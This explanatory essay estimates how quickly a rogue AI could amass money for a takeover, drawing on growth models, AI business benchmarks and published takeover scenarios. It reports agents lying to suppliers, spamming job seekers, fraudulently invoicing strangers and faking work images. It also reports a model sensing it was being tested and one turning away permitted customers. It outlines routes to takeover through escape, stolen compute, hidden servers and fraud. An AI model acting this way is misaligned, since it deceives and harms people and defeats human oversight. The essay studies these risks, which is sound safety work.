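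In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) replaces these rough estimates with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that if machines did all the work and reinvested everything they made, physical output could double about once a year with no new technology. If half the output went to people instead, output would double every 20 months. Hanson's economy needs ever-cheaper computers to grow this fast because he assumes diminishing returns, whereas Binder's basic calculation assumes that twice as many machines of every kind make twice as much.

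That rate applies only once the economy has been rebuilt for growth, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and far too little machinery. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from the series behind his essay, Binder finds that energy production could not double within two years of full automation even if people reinvested all the extra output. About four years is more realistic, and the next doubling would take roughly half as long. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that later doublings could take four to eight months if factories changed how they work, for example by dropping the offices that human staff needed and using cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

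One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* thought production of the most advanced chips might be the bottleneck. Binder replied that he was sceptical but hadn't investigated it in detail. Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day, and someone answered that automated factories can keep growing without such customers by using their own output to build more factories. If so, an economy like this would not hit the market ceiling that stopped Tegmark's Omega Team on Mechanical Turk, although a single seller within it could still run out of buyers.

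### From the economy's growth to one AI's wealth

None of these models includes an AI that owns assets. GATE has a single planner partly because its designers wanted to avoid arbitrary guesses about how AI markets would be organised. Estimating an AI's wealth from an economy's doubling time therefore requires a further assumption about what the AI owns.

An AI that lived on wages could become poorer during the boom. In Hanson's model, machine workers multiply so fast that their wages halve every two years while the economy doubles every 18 months. An AI that owned a typical mix of capital, and reinvested as much as others did, would grow richer as fast as the economy and keep the same share of it. To increase its share, it would have to save more than other owners, earn a better return, or take their property.

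Suppose an AI has $1 billion and wants a sum equal to 1% of a year's gross world product. With gross world product at $120 trillion, that is $1.2 trillion, just over ten doublings away. If the AI's money doubles every d years and the economy every D years, then its money relative to the economy doubles every

1 / (1/d − 1/D) years

The table takes d as six months.

| The economy doubles every | The AI's share doubles every | Time from $1 billion to 1% |
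|---|---|---|
| Never (no growth) | 6 months | 5.1 years |
| 22 years, about today's rate | 6.1 months | 5.2 years |
| 2 years | 8 months | 6.8 years |
| 1 year | 12 months | 10.2 years |
| 6 months | never | never |

Faster growth in the economy makes the goal harder to reach unless the AI speeds up too. In the row where the economy doubles yearly, the AI still has $1.2 trillion after 5.1 years, but the economy is by then 34 times as large, so the money equals only 0.03% of output. The smaller share would matter if the AI had to outspend governments that had also grown richer, but it might not if the AI only wanted a fixed number of robots, which would probably be much cheaper by then.

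An AI that gained on other owners only by saving more would do so slowly. On Binder's figures, an AI that reinvested everything could double its capital every 12 months, while owners who reinvested half would take 20 months. The AI's share of total capital would double every two and a half years and take about 26 years to reach 1%.

A higher return could make money grow much faster, at least for a while. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. Someone who doubled $1 billion every six weeks would have $1.2 trillion in about 14 months. But at $30,000 each, they would need to own 40 million robots, and Part 2's model of the US economy doesn't pass 20 million until around its fourth year, so the supply of robots would slow them down long before they reached $1.2 trillion. The six-week payback also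 depends on robots being scarce enough that their work still sells at human wages.

### Whether one project could outgrow the rest

Yudkowsky outlines a case against any single AI pulling far ahead. He attributes it to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. The argument is that one AI is small compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, so no single agent will contribute more than a tiny part of the progress in AI. The economy will speed up as AI gets cheaper and does more of the work, but no one project will cause the speedup.

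In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson divides human history into foraging, farming and industry, with doubling times of about 250,000 years, 1,000 years and 15 years. These rates are for humanity as a whole, but the gains were not always evenly spread. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

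Forethought argues that if growth keeps accelerating, one country could go further, widening an early lead until it produced more than 99% of world output. The argument applies only to a country or trading bloc that already has over half of world output, and it is weaker if others can copy the leader's technology. An AI's $1 billion would equal less than a thousandth of 1% of a year's gross world product, and multiplying that by eight, as Britain did, would still leave it below a hundredth of 1%. The argument fits an AI that already controls a powerful country much better than one trying to get rich.

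Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't have to wait for the economy to grow. It could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing servers, neither of which requires a new chip factory. By the time those gains ran out, it might be clever enough to build molecular machines from custom proteins ordered from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. If this were possible, the AI would need very little money, and the economy's doubling time would hardly matter. But he presents this as a rough scenario and doesn't calculate how long it would take.

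Davidson's model gives some support to the first part. He expects less than a year between AI that matches professionals at all cognitive tasks and AI that far surpasses them, mostly because so many AIs would be working on better software. Using that ability to build molecular machines would need progress in physical technology that his model doesn't cover.

### The argument that people will adopt AI slowly

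Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a slower pace in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting those products widely used. The last step depends on how fast people, companies and institutions change their habits. Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned buildings and working practices around electric motors.

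In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Running a business or an unfamiliar construction project involves a lot of open-ended work.

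Some models give much lower growth rates than those above. RAND, a research organisation, simulated 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to economic growth. Added to 3% annual growth, that would double the economy in about ten and a half years. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that growth at ten times today's rate is plausible, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Epoch AI has since written that such growth may occur in a wider range of scenarios than it had expected.

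Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He expects AI workers to fit in more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like railways or cars, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. If some tasks still needed people, workers freed from other tasks could do them. With one task in 20 left to humans, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Governments could ban the robots, but any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, which don't deal directly with the public and so meet less regulation and distrust.

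These are good replies to anyone who thinks rapid growth will never happen, but they give less support to the idea that an AI could amass a fortune within months. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive, but those few years are far longer than a fast takeover scenario allows. His calculations also start from full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little information about how likely it was.

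Davidson writes that the delays could disappear if an AI well beyond human ability sped up its own deployment or removed people's power to hold it back. In the second case, the AI would take over before it amassed the wealth.

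## What AI agents have earned so far

Most estimates of how fast an AI could get rich depend on what one copy earns after paying for its compute. Since 2025, several groups have measured this by giving AI agents a shop, a trading account or freelance jobs.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a yardstick for such trials in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted a test of entrepreneurship to replace the Turing test, which chatbots can now pass by imitating human writing. According to Analytics India Magazine, an AI would start with $100,000 and be told to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". Reaching $1 million takes 3.3 doublings, or one every 27 days if "a few months" means three. The AI commentator Nina Schick's version allows six months, or one doubling every 55 days. In 2024 she expected an AI to manage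 it within three to five years.

Nobody has reported an AI passing the test unaided. In *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), Suleyman still describes it as a milestone to watch for and now specifies that the AI must make the money legally.

### A simulated vending machine

The longest series of measurements comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the company's simulated vending machine, partly to test whether models can acquire capital, which they would need in many scenarios where AI is dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order.

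In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year, paying $2 a day for it. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email and sets its own prices. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat it, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the average year-end bank balance over several runs.

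Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with about $8,000, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google. By mid-November the record had doubled. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, lists balances of $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon and $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra.

These agents cost little to run. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. The best agent makes about $16,000 a year, roughly a third of the $50,000 wage assumed earlier for each of Karnofsky's copies, and compute takes only a small part of that. Having a single vending machine limits the agent's income, as does how well it runs the machine. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's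 *Vending-Bench 2*. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

A model can score low for reasons other than poor business skill. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, came twelfth with $9,628. According to 新智元, the model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that its trading partners were fake. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result.

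A misaligned AI might have fewer scruples than the models in these tests, but it is unclear how much that would help. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers, for example by inventing lower quotes from competitors. GPT-6 Astra made more money than any of them without lying.

### Shops with real customers

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and according to The Decoder, Andon Labs handled the physical goods. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold them tungsten cubes for far less than it had paid.

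The second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper software for tracking customers and stock, and added a second AI as chief executive. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. The sums were small. A news summary, *Project Vend*, mentions a day with $408.75 of revenue and progress of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. If the shop met this target every quarter, it would take in only $60,000 a year across three cities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* adds that employees could still manipulate the AI and that it ran into more legal trouble.

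Other shops had mixed results. A newspaper gave two agents $1,000 to run a kiosk in its offices, and they went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in AI companies' offices, with total sales of over $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It charged the agents a fee for restocking and other physical work. In 2026 it also put an agent in charge of a Stockholm café after people had signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

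These shops had customers within walking distance, many of whom worked in AI and were curious about the experiment. An AI selling to strangers online would have to find its own customers.

### Businesses that start from nothing

Two recent trials tested how much money AI agents can make. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* described one in which seven leading models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, in one case for more than 40 hours without a break.

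Some of the agents broke rules. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so nobody knows how much money the fraud would have brought in.

Each agent used about $400 of computing, more than its starting funds, for a total of about $2,800. Over 72 hours, that is about $5.60 an hour per agent, compared with the $1 assumed in the earlier calculations for rogue copies. A cheaper model would reduce the cost, but an agent paying for its own computing at this rate would have run out of money before the end of the trial.

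Starting with an established product didn't help much either. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a separate trial in which the agent took over a working iPhone app with 61 users. After 24 hours, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50.

Andon Labs published the results of a larger trial, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in December 2026. The name recalls Suleyman's target. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five online businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business got $1,000 (a hundredth of Suleyman's $100,000), a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and the ability to create further agents. The businesses had to deliver within 24 hours and could not send unsolicited messages or sell anything a customer could get by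 asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business, before compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses and asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. Gemini 4 Neon was more independent and twice entered an invented birth date on a form, but it lost the most money.

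The businesses spent a total of about $3,570 and took in $826, or 23 cents per dollar spent. Claude's five businesses took in 41 cents per dollar. Its most successful products were funeral programmes and reports that builders need for energy permits. All of its buyers came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If 4% had bought something, Claude's revenue would have been around $1,640 against spending of $1,710, before the cost of filling the extra orders. So the models may be closer to breaking even than their losses suggest. Three days is also a short time for a new business, which has to pay for advertising before it finds out what sells.

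### Freelance jobs

An AI could avoid having to choose a business by doing jobs that clients already want done. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to measure how often agents can do this. The index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, these projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. People compare each agent's result with a paid professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of results that pass.

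When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent's automation rate was 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this as a substantial advance over earlier models.

The projects are worth about $144,000 altogether, an average of $600 each. If the projects that Fable 5 completed were typical, it would have earned about $97 for each one it attempted. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) gives the spending limit per project as $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, which makes a rough profit calculation possible:

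| Model | Automation rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending limit | Pay for each dollar at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | $97 | $150 | $0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | $1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | $0.76 |

If each model used its whole budget every time, the most capable would lose the most and the second most capable would just break even. Actual returns may be better, since the agents could stop before spending the full budget, or worse, since the projects an AI can finish are probably simpler and lower-paid than average.

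An agent that knew in advance which jobs it could do would take only those and collect $600 for at most $150 of computing, a return of at least four to one. But current models are poor judges of such work. AI graders tested as a replacement for the index's human graders overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model.

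Real freelancing also involves finding clients, agreeing on what they want and getting paid, none of which the index covers. For similar reasons, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. Newer models still fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

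### Trading contests

Trading in financial markets requires no clients or deliveries, and a few contests have let models trade with real money. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the research lab Nof1 ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency on the Hyperliquid exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the models used only numerical market data and no person intervened, though people supplied the money and the accounts.

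ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four models ended with between $4,126 and $5,799, so the group lost about 30% of its money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that the worst performer, OpenAI's model, lost 63%, slightly more than ForkLog's figures imply.

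Qwen gained 22% in 16 days, but one winner out of six is about what luck could produce. Bitcoin Magazine argued during the contest that traders can look brilliant until their luck runs out, and that only long, repeated trials with real money could separate skill from chance. The other models' losses are also weak evidence that AI can't trade, since they came from only 16 days of trading a volatile asset. Much newer models might do better.

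### Truth Terminal's wallet

The largest sum people commonly credit to an AI agent belonged to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the developer Andy Ayrey set up to post on X. In July 2024, a venture capitalist gave it $50,000 in cryptocurrency. That October it began promoting GOAT, a new joke token. Unchained quotes a fund manager who pointed out that neither the bot nor Ayrey had created the token, and that the number of holders had quickly grown from 4,000 to 40,000.

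Truth Terminal owned only a small fraction of the GOAT token, but headlines quoted the token's entire market value, with one calling it a "$268 Million Memecoin". Blockworks put the bot's wallet at a little over $500,000 when GOAT's market value was just under $300 million. IQ.wiki gives a later figure of $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT, when the market value had passed $400 million. Both wallet figures are about 0.2% of the token's market value at the time.

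Ayrey controlled the money. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he managed the wallet and would later move it to a trust or similar legal entity. The bot could only write text, so it couldn't have traded the tokens itself.

The wallet became worth millions on paper, mostly through another token, Fartcoin. In January 2025 it held about 5.1 million Fartcoin, worth $7.4 million at $1.45 each, according to CryptoRank. Another 15 million, worth nearly $22 million at the same price, had already left the wallet as part of a deal.

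Nobody could have sold all of this at that price. A token's market value is the latest trade price multiplied by the number of tokens, and a large sale pushes that price down. To avoid crashing the market, Ayrey's side sold the 15 million tokens privately to a buyer who was expected to hold them for a long time.

On paper, the bot's holdings exceeded the $1 million in Suleyman's test. But strangers had given it the tokens, and Ayrey held the wallet and arranged the sale. A newer agent could run its own wallet, which would make it less dependent on people. It would still need tens of thousands of people to find its jokes funny at the right moment, and thousands of other bots have tried to go viral without getting rich.

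### How fast the money doubled

The trials with a known start and finish give rough doubling times, or halving times for those that lost money. The last two rows exclude the cost of compute.

| Case | Money at start and end | Time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's Omega Team | any sum, doubled | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Suleyman's test | $100,000 to $1 million | 3 months | 27 days |
| Alpha Arena's winner | $10,000 to $12,231 | 16 days | 55 days |
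| Best score on Vending-Bench 2 | $500 to $16,484 | 1 simulated year | 72 days |
| All six models in Alpha Arena | $60,000 to $42,298 | 16 days | halves in 32 days |
| Andon Labs' 15 online businesses | $15,000 to $12,258 | 77 hours | halves in 11 days |

The best vending-machine agent took more than 200 times as long as the Omega Team to double its money. Alpha Arena's winner would have passed the six-month version of Suleyman's test if it had kept up its pace, but its five rivals' results show how unlikely that was.

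The 72-day doubling time is an average over a year in which growth probably slowed a lot. One machine brings in about $44 a day. If that income arrived evenly, the agent would double its first $500 in 11 days, but the last doubling, from about $8,000 to $16,000, would take six months. The agent can't invest the extra money because the simulation gives it only one machine.

Suppose instead that the agent could open another equally good machine whenever it had $500 to spare. Its money would grow by almost 9% a day and double every eight days. Starting with $1,000, it would reach $1 billion in a little over five months. This is close to the fastest growth that the measurements can support, and it is still 24 times slower than Tegmark's rate. It would also require two million vending machines, each in a place with plenty of customers, and a supplier willing to rent them out for $2 a day each.

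### Better agents in fuller markets

These results describe agents from 2025 and 2026, and the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixfold in eight months. If an agent could complete half of the projects at $150 an attempt, it would earn an average of $300 per attempt. That is two dollars for every dollar spent, the same return the Omega Team gets on Mechanical Turk. If clients took a week to pay, the agent's money would double weekly.

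Most of the trials also had limits that a rogue AI could ignore: they were short, and they used models whose developers had trained them to behave well. In Andon Labs' December trial, Claude refused to give a false birth date because that would be a lie about identity. An AI without such training could open accounts that Claude wouldn't, but Gemini 4 Neon's results suggest that this alone doesn't bring in customers.

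However, most of these tests measure one agent at a time, while the high estimates assume thousands or millions. Andon Labs put three agents' machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol's average balance fell from $14,428 when it was alone to $10,530, Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930, and Claude Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094. Together they had 22% less than the sum of their separate results, which is a modest drop, but each agent faced only two competitors.

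Freelance data hint at what happens when many more sellers enter the market. 虎嗅's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of data from the freelancing site Upwork, reports that contracts for generative AI and creative work rose 90% in a year while average pay per contract fell 13%. Total spending therefore grew by about 65%, so the market had room for many more sellers at slightly lower prices. Most of those sellers were presumably people using AI tools, and the income of those who did only basic AI work fell 28%.

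Customers can also do the easiest jobs themselves with a chatbot. The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, and contracts worth $500 or less declined particularly sharply. An AI starting with little money and no reputation would probably look for its first work among those small jobs.

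## How much money a takeover is assumed to need

Published arguments imply that a takeover would need anywhere from tens of millions of dollars a year to $30 trillion a year. An AI agent that makes $16,000 a year from a vending machine is far short of both, but how far depends on which figure is right. Writers who disagree about how fast an AI could get enough money often start from different assumptions about how much is enough.

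### A quarter of the world's output

The highest figure, about $21 trillion a year, comes from the LessWrong commenter who doubted that high-frequency trading could make an AI powerful. The commenter defined taking over the world as capturing about 25% of gross world product, which was then about $85 trillion, and considered this definition conservative. He or she compared the sum to buying Apple, Exxon, Walmart, General Electric, Microsoft and IBM ten times over every year, or to employing one person in four.

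Gross world product is now $120 trillion, which puts the threshold at $30 trillion a year. An AI that had gone from $1,000 to $1 billion in 20 doublings would need almost 15 more to have $30 trillion, which is only one year's worth.

The 25% threshold is useful for showing how small a billion dollars is on this scale. But it measures an AI's share of the economy, and control can come in other ways. Karnofsky points out in his Cold Takes essay that many fairly small countries have enough weapons and allies to make others hesitate to attack them. None has close to a quarter of the world's output. Conversely, an AI could earn a quarter of the world's income and still depend on courts and police to protect its property. The 25% figure fits a takeover in which the AI buys control from willing sellers, but it is probably much too high for one that uses force or deception.

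Another LessWrong commenter argued that "taking over" 1% of the world is ordinary, because it can just mean getting very rich through trade. By that measure, $1.2 trillion a year would be a hundredth of the way to taking over the world. But people could still tax or confiscate that fortune, so it wouldn't give the AI irreversible control.

### A property safe from shutdown

Karnofsky assumes that AIs need far less money to begin a takeover. In his scenario there are many AIs, but people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of their servers. The AIs therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots. Once they have it, they can earn money and buy more property and computing power.

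He doesn't say what a headquarters would cost, but his figure for running a copy allows a rough estimate. That figure implies that one H100 chip could run about ten copies. The table assumes a rent of $2 per chip per hour and leaves out land, robots and factories.

| Copies | H100 chips | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | $1.8 million |
| 1 million | 100,000 | $1.8 billion |
| 300 million | 30 million | $526 billion |

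A small company could afford to run a thousand copies. Three hundred million would need about two-thirds of the computing power that the *Compute Forecast* implies for the whole world at the end of 2026. *AI 2027* puts the power demand of all the world's AI that year at 38 gigawatts, and two-thirds of that is about 25 gigawatts, more than four times what the scenario's fictional leading company uses. A site drawing 25 gigawatts would be very hard to hide, though Karnofsky suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit into a relatively small space, perhaps underground. He also allows for many separate headquarters, some of them on servers whose owners don't know the AIs are there.

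Chip rents might not stay at $2 an hour either. If a chip could do the work of an engineer who earns $250,000 a year, its owner would want to charge close to that. A million copies would then cost up to $25 billion a year.

The sceptic and Karnofsky disagree less than their figures suggest, because Karnofsky estimates the money needed to start the process and the sceptic estimates the money needed by the end. Karnofsky thinks his AIs' own economy could grow to match or exceed that of humans, which would put them well past the 25% threshold. The headquarters would have to grow enormously to get there, and Karnofsky doesn't estimate how long that would take.

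Money also matters more in one version of his argument than in the other. In the main version, people create huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, so the AIs only need to find a safe base and coordinate. In the second, people deliberately run very few human-level AIs, so an AI that escaped would have to break into enough servers to run a few copies, recruit some human allies and earn the money to rent more computing. From outside, it might look like a group of people renting servers for a trading business. While earning that money, it would face the same market ceilings and shutdowns as any other population of rogue copies.

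*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* suggests the AIs might not have to buy a headquarters. If governments feared attacks on their AI projects, they might build fortified research sites with their own power supplies and an isolated, nationalistic staff. An AI working there would already have most of what Karnofsky's headquarters provides. The same essay calculates that training Karnofsky's AI would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices. Computing has become cheaper since then, but the developer would still have to spend a very large sum before the AI existed.

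### What money does in the best-known stories

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer 2025), the takeover depends on secrecy and control of an AI company more than on money. A leading company trains an AI called U3 in the first half of 2025. U3 secretly gains control of the company's computing infrastructure and keeps improving there, so it avoids the chip shortage that a rogue AI would face. It also spreads to rival countries and independent networks, and recruits people to help it. It attacks in June 2026 and defeats the remaining resistance by the end of the year. The helpers and hidden industrial bases would presumably cost something.

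In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 is working against its developer, OpenBrain, by September 2027. It doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy. It designs a successor, Agent-5, that shares its aims. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, and the AIs kill almost everyone in mid-2030.

This scenario involves more money than the others, but the AI doesn't have to earn or own it. The AI gains land and factories by making other people rich. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in special economic zones where the AI plans the factories. By 2029, the early investors are trillionaires, which makes it fairly easy to persuade other countries to open their own zones.

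Political trust can be worth a lot of money in the scenario. In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A government could order that transfer, whereas renting the extra 30% at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $400 billion a year on the *Compute Forecast*'s figures.

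The third story is about Sable, the AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, Galvanic. It then gains access to 2,000 GPUs through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and computing capacity diverted from server farms. Over the next two months, copies of a smaller version also run scams and take freelance jobs, using AI-generated video to get through interviews.

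At $2 an hour each, 2,000 GPUs would cost about $35 million a year. If the Bybit thieves could have used 5% of their haul, they could have paid for two years. But Galvanic gives Sable 200,000 GPUs, 100 times as many, for a single 16-hour test. Sable's own 2,000 would need 67 days to do the same amount of computing.

The number of chips matters more for Sable than for most AIs. In passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable thinks better when it runs on more chips at once. AI in Context's video retelling instead has Sable run as many separate copies, which is closer to how current models work.

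Other people provide most of Sable's later computing power. Companies run it on their networks, the public uses the smaller version, and during a global emergency that Sable has caused, people devote every GPU in the world to Sable. It becomes superintelligent three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory.

| Story | Time to takeover | Main source of computing | What money does |
|---|---|---|---|
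| Branwen's 2022 story | under a month from the AI's arrival | rented chips, then other people's devices | several hundred million dollars, spent within days |
| Clymer | about 6 months from open attack | its developer's infrastructure | a minor part |
| *AI 2027* | almost 3 years from turning hostile | its developer's data centres | trillions, from investors |
| Sable | about 3 years from escape | stolen or rented chips, then everyone's | helps pay for an early base |

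In all four stories, the AI gets most of its computing power from machines that other people have paid for. Only Branwen's AI spends a large sum of its own, on rented chips that it soon replaces with hijacked devices. The story with the most money is one of the slowest, because the money goes into factories, which take time to build.

Four stories by writers who share many assumptions are weak evidence about what a takeover would cost, and a writer who wants a fast plot has a reason to leave out slow fundraising. According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the details of Sable's strategy as speculative illustrations and predict only the ending, so the figure of 2,000 GPUs is an example of a plausible start. Still, these writers could have given their AIs any income, and none of them made a long period of earning the main route to power.

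### What money can't hurry

An AI with plenty of cash could quickly get things that already exist. It could outbid other customers for chips already in data centres, offer high wages to unemployed people, and send small, valuable parts by air instead of by sea. Making new things takes much longer, and extra money shortens the wait only a little.

The blog post *Silicon Leash* estimates that an advanced chip plant costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The plant also needs lithography machines that cost $180 million to $380 million each. Only one company, ASML, makes them, and it depends on more than 5,000 suppliers. If an AI had $1 billion and doubled it every week, it could afford a $32 billion plant after five weeks, but it would then wait at least three years for the first chips.

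The total time is the time spent earning plus the time spent building. Suppose an AI starts with $1,000 and needs $1 billion, then three years of construction. Earning the money takes 20 weeks if it doubles weekly, and about one week if it doubles every eight hours. Doubling 21 times as often therefore shortens the total time by only 11%.

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* applies this objection to AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that self-replicating robot factories could quickly cover the Nevada desert. Making far more of one advanced product requires more of every component and of the materials that go into them. People also have to approve the plans and move the goods, which they do slowly.

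*AI 2027* assumes some delays even after its AI becomes superintelligent. New medicines appear every week but still move through approval very slowly. In special economic zones, governments waive the rules, investors pay for everything, and the AI gives workers detailed instructions through phones and smart glasses. Even so, the factories don't reach a million robots a month until the end of 2028, a year after people have effectively lost control.

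Hiring is easy in that scenario because AI has already put many people out of work and the zones offer very high pay. An AI recruiting in secret would find it harder because it couldn't advertise and would have to trust each new helper not to report it. Davidson and Hadshar, who are optimistic about what AI-directed workers could do, still expect a tenfold rise in physical output to take up to a few years.

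Little is known about how long the building stage would take for a given AI. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests choosing a technology, specifying the number of AI workers and the equipment they can use, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. It says that almost nobody does this.

### How much a superhuman AI could do without

As Yudkowsky has argued, a superhuman AI might avoid most of these delays, and need little money, by improving its own software and using machines that already exist. It might also persuade the people who run factories to do what it wants. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, distinguishes two delays that sceptics expect. A shortage of computing power could slow AI progress, and construction times and regulations could slow automation. In *AI 2027*, better software overcomes much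 of the first delay before the factories are built, and a superintelligence then works on the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares think events could move much faster than they do in the Sable story. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. They could have had Sable become superintelligent while still at Galvanic, which would have removed the months of theft and freelance work. In the book's last stage, the superintelligence takes about a week to develop molecular factories that copy themselves as often as once an hour.

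This reply assumes that thinking can replace most physical experiments. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that product design has always depended on trial and error, and that no amount of intelligence could fully simulate how real materials behave. Even if that is true, a cleverer designer might need five attempts where people need a hundred. The book answers that experiments on molecules can be very fast, since nothing has to move far and many can run at once. The AI would still need its first set of laboratory equipment, and Sable has three years of access to human industry before it reaches that stage.

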